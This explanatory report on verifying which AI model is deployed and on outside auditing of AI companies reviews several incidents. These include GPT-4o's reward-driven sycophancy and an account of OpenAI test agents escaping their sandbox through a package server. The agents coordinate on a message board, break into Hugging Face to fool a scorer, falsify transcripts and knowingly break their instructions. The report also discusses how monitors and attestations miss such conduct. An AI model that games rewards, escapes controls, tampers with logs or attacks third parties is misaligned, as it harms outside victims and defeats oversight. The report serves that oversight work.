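- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

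OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly concerned malicious users. The update scored well but made the company's experts uneasy. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal this fault because it judged the new version partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added a reward based on the same kind of rating during training. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will score better on a test that counts approval. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

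OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations in the release process measured it. OpenAI therefore had no estimate of how often the model broke that rule, which is the rate e in the payment provider's argument.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. A qualitative warning could now stop a release even if the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

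An attestation of the build would have passed, because the running model was the one OpenAI had approved. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a company that had tested ChatGPT for its own staff had no warning that its results might be out of date. A new hash in the attestation would have shown customers that the model had changed, but not whether the new version was better or worse.

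OpenAI later found a more trivial failure of the same kind. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's replies after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company was already checking the model for verbal tics, and it included "goblin" because a safety researcher had noticed the word a few times and asked for it to be counted. The cause was a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. This personality produced 2.5 percent of all replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as common per reply as elsewhere. The habit also spread to replies without the personality. No hash would have revealed the problem, and a test would have revealed it only if someone had thought to look for the word.

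### Claude: the right model on faulty servers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens.
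- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic put a wrong configuration on its TPU servers. The model then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belonged in the text. A person who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and code might contain obvious errors.
- **Compilation.** On 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens. This exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

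A workaround for an earlier problem had hidden the compiler bug. Anthropic's software chooses each token from among the most probable ones. On the TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was the most probable, and the software sometimes left that token out of the choice. Anthropic worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround. This exposed the compiler bug, which made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results. The errors depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

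Anthropic published the share of affected requests only for the routing fault. That share began at 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests and rose after 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers misrouted more of them. It peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

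About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect many users, because each user sends many requests. If every message had an independent 0.8 percent chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30 percent chance of at least one error:

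1 − (1 − 0.008)^45 ≈ 0.30.

Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. The errors were therefore not independent, and some users were affected much more than others.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Even if it never recovered, a fault in 0.8 percent of replies could lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Anthropic also wasn't running its quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where the routing went wrong. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

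Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with that day's change to how requests were distributed. It reversed the faulty configuration on 2 September, deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, and removed the new token-selection code model by model from 4 September until at least 12 September. It confirmed the compiler bug only for Haiku 3.5 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on the live service.

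Anthropic also states in the post-mortem that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load, but customers had no way to check this. A signed measurement of the weights and serving settings for each reply would have given Anthropic evidence against the suspicion that it was serving a weaker model to save money.

### Which check would have caught which fault

In the table, a hash means comparing hashes with the developer's latest approved version. The whole build includes the serving settings and the compiled code. Replay means re-running on a trusted copy of the model, with the approved prompt and settings. The last two columns describe what happened, while the others are judgements about checks that the developers did not report using.

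| Fault | Hash of the prompt | Hash of the whole build | Replay | Tests before release | Users' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: unauthorised prompt | Yes | Yes | Probably | Bypassed | Within about a day |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | No | No | No | Missed it | Helped within three days |
| Claude: routing | No | Only if the check knows which servers suit the request | Probably, with enough samples | Missed it | Helped, with a fix after 30 days |
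| Claude: corrupted output | No | Only if the settings differed from the approved ones | Probably | Missed it | Helped, with a fix after 8 days |
| Claude: compiler bug | No | No | Probably, on other hardware | Missed it | Helped, with a first fix after 9 or 10 days |

A hash of the weights alone would have caught none of the five, which is why the table leaves it out.

A hash of the whole build might have missed all three faults. In the routing fault, the servers for long texts were presumably running an approved configuration, so their hash would have been on the approved list. Detecting the fault would also have required checking that each request went to the right configuration. For the corrupted output, the result depends on how the wrong setting was introduced. The hashes would differ if someone mistyped an approved value, but match if Anthropic had approved the wrong one. The compiler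 bug was part of the program that Anthropic had built and meant to deploy, so the hash would have matched.

Replay would have been more useful for the Claude faults because it compares what the system produces. A small program that reproduced the compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a replay that did not use TPUs could have revealed the missing tokens. The bug was erratic, so a replay on TPUs might have produced the same error or a different one. Replay could also have exposed the change to Grok, because comments about South Africa in an answer about software would have been very improbable under the approved prompt. It would not have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the trusted copy would have been just as sycophantic. All three developers kept their models' weights secret, so only they, or someone they trusted, could have run a full replay.

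An auditor who replays only a sample can also miss a rare fault. At the peak rate of 0.18 percent on Bedrock, the auditor would need to sample about 1,700 replies to have a 95 percent chance of including one from the wrong kind of server.

For GPT-4o, the entry for tests before release is the easiest to change. A sycophancy evaluation might well have caught the problem, and OpenAI already had a reason in its Model Spec to have one. Such testing would not have stopped the change to Grok's prompt, because a person who bypasses the review also bypasses any tests in it.

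A customer could learn more from the hash of the whole build by comparing it with the hash of the version they last tested, whether or not the developer has approved a newer one. This comparison would have flagged the GPT-4o update, the wrong configuration and the new token-selection code as changes, but it would also have flagged every harmless update. In October 2025, after complaints about OpenAI's Codex, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools. The team concluded that the line breaks did not affect performance, but they would have completely changed a hash of the text.

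The Codex investigation also shows how many versions one product can have. The team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing 80 more. Ten independent switches allow 1,024 configurations, and nobody is likely to test them all. The team also found in its evaluations that Codex did slightly worse on some older machines, and it took those machines out of service.

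### Claude Code in 2026

A later incident makes replay look less useful for agents. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 14 April 2026 that users were complaining about Claude again. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's agent products. The API and the systems that run the models were working normally.

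On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that influences how long the model thinks, from high to medium. This made the agent faster but somewhat less capable. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and let users reverse it, though most kept the new default. After further complaints, it restored the higher default on 7 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt for the model to keep its messages short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. This was a prompt change like Grok's, but the company had approved it, so a hash of the deployed prompt would have matched the approved version.

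The third change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it took its previous steps. To save time and money, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

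Replaying the model's replies would not have revealed the fault in that case, because the fault was in what the agent's software sent to the model. The trusted copy of the model would have received the same shortened history and produced much the same answer. To detect the fault, an auditor would have had to replay the whole agent, including the code that assembles each request.

Many of Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public one, so their experience was partly evidence about a different build. Comparing the two versions' hashes would have made this obvious, and Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. But using the public version would not have been enough to expose the bug that deleted reasoning. An unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public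 builds. The bug also appeared only after a long pause, so a test would have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns.

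## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had a detailed record of what the attacker had done but didn't know who was responsible, while OpenAI knew which agents it was running but not what they were doing. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that the attackers were probably its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

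Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It analysed the events with GLM 5.2, an open model that it could run on its own hardware. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that commercial providers' guardrails could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

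### What OpenAI knew while the agents ran

OpenAI chose the models, the test and the sandbox, and describes all three in its technical report of 26 August. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a target program through a specified flaw. Each agent worked in its own isolated container without direct internet access, but could install software through an internal package server.

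The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that package server. OpenAI did not know that the isolation had failed, or that agents in separate containers were exchanging messages and attacking another company. The table gives the main dates.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training, and left one another messages | A team noticed around this time |
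| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server, which they had already taken over | Found the takeover and shut the server down |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Had restarted the tests after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
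| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected its agents with the intrusion |

The alert on 19 July concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. Each company needed the other's evidence to make the connection. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server.

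OpenAI partly knew what its agents were doing. On 27 June, the staff who responded to the network scan understood that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents were not aware of the board or its significance. The repairs made before the restart closed the flaws that OpenAI had found, but the same kind of agent then returned to the same kind of test and found others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reasonably describes this as a failure to act on warnings.

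The agents also ran as a different build from the one customers use. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and system prompt of OpenAI's commercial products. A hash of GPT-5.6 Sol's weights would be the same with or without that software and prompt.

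### Reading 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based mainly on a copy of the message board and on transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and written reasoning.

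The copy of the board contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with "zz", a prefix that the agents used for messages. Most were fragments of larger files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They estimated that a few thousand more were among the items they could not classify, which explains the published total of over 70,000.

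To find the agents, OpenAI searched all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for traces of the main board. The search returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of about 1,200 agents presumably comes from these 1,196 transcripts. Including earlier selections, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

The figure of about 700 participants comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used to classify every transcript by whether it contained attacks on Hugging Face or work that clearly supported them, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. The 700 therefore include agents that helped without entering Hugging Face's systems.

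To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. With one message unaccounted for, the 95 percent upper bound on the share written by missing agents is about 4.7 percent. This is consistent with the investigators' estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95 percent of the messages. Because of gaps within the transcripts, only a little over 90 percent of the messages are recorded in them.

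The same test had exposed a serious gap in the data from the first two visits. OpenAI had selected those transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face to an author in that set, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. OpenAI then supplied the fuller collection in mid-August. Until they had it, the investigators did not know that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts.

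### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that is supposed to prove it broke into the target. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not give access to the flag. OpenAI found that the 198 tasks no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the 898 tasks but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

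According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a universal cheat within four hours: they could compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer and searched Hugging Face for information about how it worked.

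The agents attacked another company to get past such a check, but OpenAI had not turned one on. An agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag.

To study the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or getting access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent.

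OpenAI's report gives more weight to the theft of solutions, as did early press coverage such as Fortune (2026). The difference may be smaller than it looks, because an agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy its answer or to see how the scorer had treated it. Wijk and colleagues say the motive was often ambiguous and that they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully. The 60 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about which motive came first. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some of what influenced its choice.

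There is better evidence that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was not permitted. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is consistent with the evidence, because an agent can knowingly break a rule without wanting to do damage.

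### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether the agents had attacked companies unconnected with Hugging Face, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly.

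OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has since proposed what outside assessors should be able to see.

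Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the investigators checked selected passages. The same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The investigators caught the model making mistakes. In one case, it overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. In another, it summarized how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, labelled as temporary network diagnostics, but didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. When the investigators had the model review the case again, it replied that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Those agents were also taking part in the attack, so their approval did not make the change legitimate,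 but someone had to read the passage to see the error.

### Delays before discovery

OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after the first break-in. It took much longer to discover that its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. The company learned of this in August, at least 44 days after the access. It reported the access to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of it and 84 days after it happened.

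Better monitoring could shorten the time a company takes to learn what its agents have done, but it cannot make the company tell the affected party promptly. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI began using monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions during research and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

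OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment already knowing about the incident, and says that hindsight helped it get better at finding such behaviour. A future agent may behave in a way the monitor wasn't designed to detect, or may write less about its plans.

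### Would signed records have helped?

OPAQUE cited this intrusion in support of TRACE, arguing that a sandbox's settings do not prove that its controls stayed in force. But an attestation of those settings would not have proved this either. OpenAI's network controls blocked direct connections, but the agents got out through a service they were allowed to use, so the settings could have matched the approved ones throughout the attack.

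Other measurements might have raised an alarm sooner. On 26 June, agents created administrator accounts on the package server and began adding software to it, but OpenAI did not discover the takeover until 5 July. By checking a hash of the server's accounts and added software every hour, a verifier could have detected the change about nine days earlier.

A record of the server's outgoing requests would also have been useful. OpenAI dates the first successful internet connection after the repairs to 00:06 UTC on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A program that compared each destination with a list of permitted ones could have raised an alarm then, even if the records were unsigned. OpenAI could later date many of the agents' actions to the minute, so much of the information evidently existed, but it needed a check that someone would act on.

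Hugging Face probably could not have used signed records to identify its attacker. The agents used other people's credentials and sent some requests through a machine that belonged to another company's customer. Those requests would have arrived without a TRACE record. Hugging Face could have required one from every visitor, but that would have shut out nearly all of its legitimate users.

The benefit would have been greater for the outside investigators. They had to rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered or deleted messages. If the server had submitted a hash of each message to a public transparency log when the message arrived, the investigators could have checked the copy against the log. With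 hashes of the transcripts in the log, they could have checked those too, and perhaps learned sooner how many were missing from the first selection.

But a signature would not have made the transcripts accurate, because a gateway that signed them would have signed any false results too. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified tool calls. The agents had tampered with the part of the system that carries out commands, so that the transcript could show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

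The investigators found falsifications that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the reports, published on the same day, do not resolve the difference. Rhodes and Kang's design would avoid the problem only if the agent could not tamper with the effector or the recorder, and these agents had broken out of their containers.

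Anyone could post to the message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then published public keys and began signing their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. A valid signature let the other agents confirm that an instruction came from the agent that had claimed the name on it, but the instruction could still be to continue the attack.

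Someone also has to interpret the records. A list of requests to the package server does not show whether agents are sharing useful software or planning a break-in, because installing packages is normal and OpenAI trains its models to work together when it gives them a tool for doing so. The message board made the agents' purpose clearer. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using it, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. A signed record would have given them better proof that agents were using the board, but they could still have made the same decision.

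## What outside assessors need to see: METR's proposal and the audit laws

OpenAI decided which dates the Hugging Face investigators could cover and which transcripts they received. METR, which employs two of the three investigators, published its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. The approach sets out what outsiders need to see to judge the agents inside an AI company.

Assessors first survey the serious misbehaviour that a company's models have shown in training and evaluations, and in use by the company's own staff. They then ask whether that record understates the worst risks.

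Both parts mainly concern what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm while only the company is using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. The third reason is evaluation awareness. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument. Most of the agents in that case used a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no test of a finished product would have included it.

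The second part is harder because a short list of incidents has several possible explanations. The models may behave well, the monitors may miss incidents, or the models may not yet have had an opportunity to do worse. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an alignment assessment would catch a misaligned model. Assessors can check whether the model itself can fool the tests, or plant misbehaviour in similar models and see whether the tests find it.

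Suppose assessors plant 20 kinds of misbehaviour and the company's monitors catch 18. If the monitors have found nine real incidents, the true number might be about 9 / 0.9 = 10. This correction assumes that real misbehaviour is as easy to detect as the planted kind, which is doubtful if the model is trying to hide it. It also helps to attack the monitors directly. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders tried to defeat the internal monitoring at Anthropic and at OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities, so neither company's list of detected incidents is likely to be complete.

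### Transcripts, checkpoints and 400 million tokens a minute

For the survey, assessors need internal transcripts, because a summary contains only what its author noticed and chose to include. They also need transcripts that the company's monitors didn't flag. Suppose a company has 10 million transcripts, of which its monitors flagged 10,000. If assessors read 3,000 of the others at random and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of the unflagged transcripts contain any. There could still be about 10,000 missed cases, as many as the monitors flagged.

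METR therefore asks for enough computing capacity for models to read about 400 million input tokens a minute, more than a person could read in two years without stopping. Input tokens are the text a model reads. They make up most of what it processes here, because its verdict on a transcript may be only a few lines long.

The figure seems less excessive when the misbehaviour is rare. If one transcript in a million contains something serious and the average transcript is 20,000 tokens long, an assessor has to read about 3 million transcripts, or 60 billion tokens, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case. This takes two and a half hours at METR's rate. At a hundredth of that rate it takes more than ten days, and the assessor has to start again for each new question.

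The company's own model is the easiest to use for reading transcripts on its premises, but it may share the faults of the models under study. A competitor's model would be more independent, though few companies will want to give it their transcripts.

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. A transcript shows that a behaviour happened once, but with the right checkpoint, assessors can put the model in the same situation a thousand times and count how often the behaviour recurs. They can also test earlier checkpoints to find out when it began, which may reveal the stage of training that caused it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company already tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Outsiders who receive only the final model cannot do this.

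METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. Interviews matter partly because assessors can only request records they know about, and an engineer may mention a training run missing from the list the company supplied.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

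Some of METR's request overlaps with what companies now call embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) defines embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions,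 and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but a detail about how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of why the model misbehaves.

On 15 October, the day after METR's proposal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Under the terms NDTV reports, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

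This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, started there.

METR has published three documents about Anthropic since the announcement, but all of them came from other arrangements:

- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions.
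- In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.
- On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. METR added that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold already.

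The third document is a good sign for independence, since METR publicly disagreed with the company. The second is a warning about redaction. METR could freely state its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another expert would have reached the same conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

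None of the three gives the rate at which Anthropic's agents break their instructions in use. But the acceleration study shows that four people with 11 weeks of access can reach their own conclusion, and that the public may still have to take it largely on trust.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

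Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claims this definite are an improvement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The third claim is hard to support, though, because a single transcript can refute it. Assessors would need all the transcripts, or a sample from a collection they know to be complete. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised "selected" models and checkpoints, "relevant" training data, and the behaviour that its monitors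 flagged. If OpenAI does the selecting, the assessors need a way to check what it left out.

The agreement also bars Apollo Research from publishing something it learned in an employee interview unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation". An attestation is a statement by the company, so readers would still be relying on the operator's own claim. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

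### Are the transcripts complete?

An assessor can start from actions that agents are known to have taken and look for the matching transcripts. The Hugging Face investigators discovered this way that their first collection was missing most of the relevant activity. The method works only where an action left a trace outside the transcripts.

Counting requests is more general. Every request to a model passes through the company's serving system, which can count it whether or not anybody keeps the transcript. Suppose the servers handled 500 million internal requests in a month, and the transcripts account for 499 million. The missing million is only 0.2 percent of the total, but it could include every request from 1,200 agents, about as many as exchanged messages before the Hugging Face intrusion, if each made 500 requests (600,000 in all). The company would have to explain the missing requests,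 not just report that 99.8 percent of the records were present.

The count comes from the company too, and deployment evidence could help check it. The servers could attest that their software counts every request and sends a hash of every transcript to a public log, so a missing transcript would leave a hash with no matching file. The company would also have to log each hash before redacting anything, and mark which files it later redacted.

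Two gaps remain. First, a copy of the model running on a machine outside the system would not produce any counts or hashes, so assessors also need an inventory of the machines that can hold the weights. Second, even a complete set of transcripts can include false ones. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies treat their recording tools as security-critical infrastructure.

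### Is the assessed model the deployed one?

Even without any deception, assessors could spend four months on a checkpoint while customers use another version. METR's review of the models of 15 July appeared 113 days later, and by then METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The assessors' report includes the hash of the build they assessed, and customers compare it with the hash that the serving machines attest to. Attestable Audits uses the same method for benchmark scores, with a signed score instead of a report written by people.

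The hash has to cover the whole build, since the software and prompt of OpenAI's commercial products could make a model far less likely to attack outside infrastructure. Findings about the bare model might therefore greatly overstate the risk from the products customers use. Tests of a product could also understate the risk when researchers use the model without the product's safeguards. Each transcript should record the hash of the build that produced it, so that assessors can calculate a separate rate of misbehaviour for each build.

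This arrangement fits Anthropic's restrictions fairly well. A hash doesn't reveal a model's architecture, and checking an attestation doesn't require customer data. METR could also buy ordinary access to Claude and compare its replies with those of the checkpoint it assessed. But without access to customers' conversations, METR would have to infer from internal use and tests how the deployed model behaves with its users.

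### What the rules ask for

So far, assessors see what companies allow them to see. Mother Jones contrasts them with bank examiners, who must meet rigorous standards of independence. Several rules now concern logging or auditing, but they require different kinds of evidence.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence of behaviour. For systems it classifies as high-risk, Article 12 requires automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 also requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance after its sale or release to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act.

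These duties require controls (a working logger and a monitoring plan) and evidence of conduct, which the provider mostly gathers itself. Article 12 does not require anyone to sign the logs or make them tamper-evident. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a system, but it does not require providers to prove to customers which build is running.

An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk. The refund agent probably would not, because ordinary customer service is not among the listed uses. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

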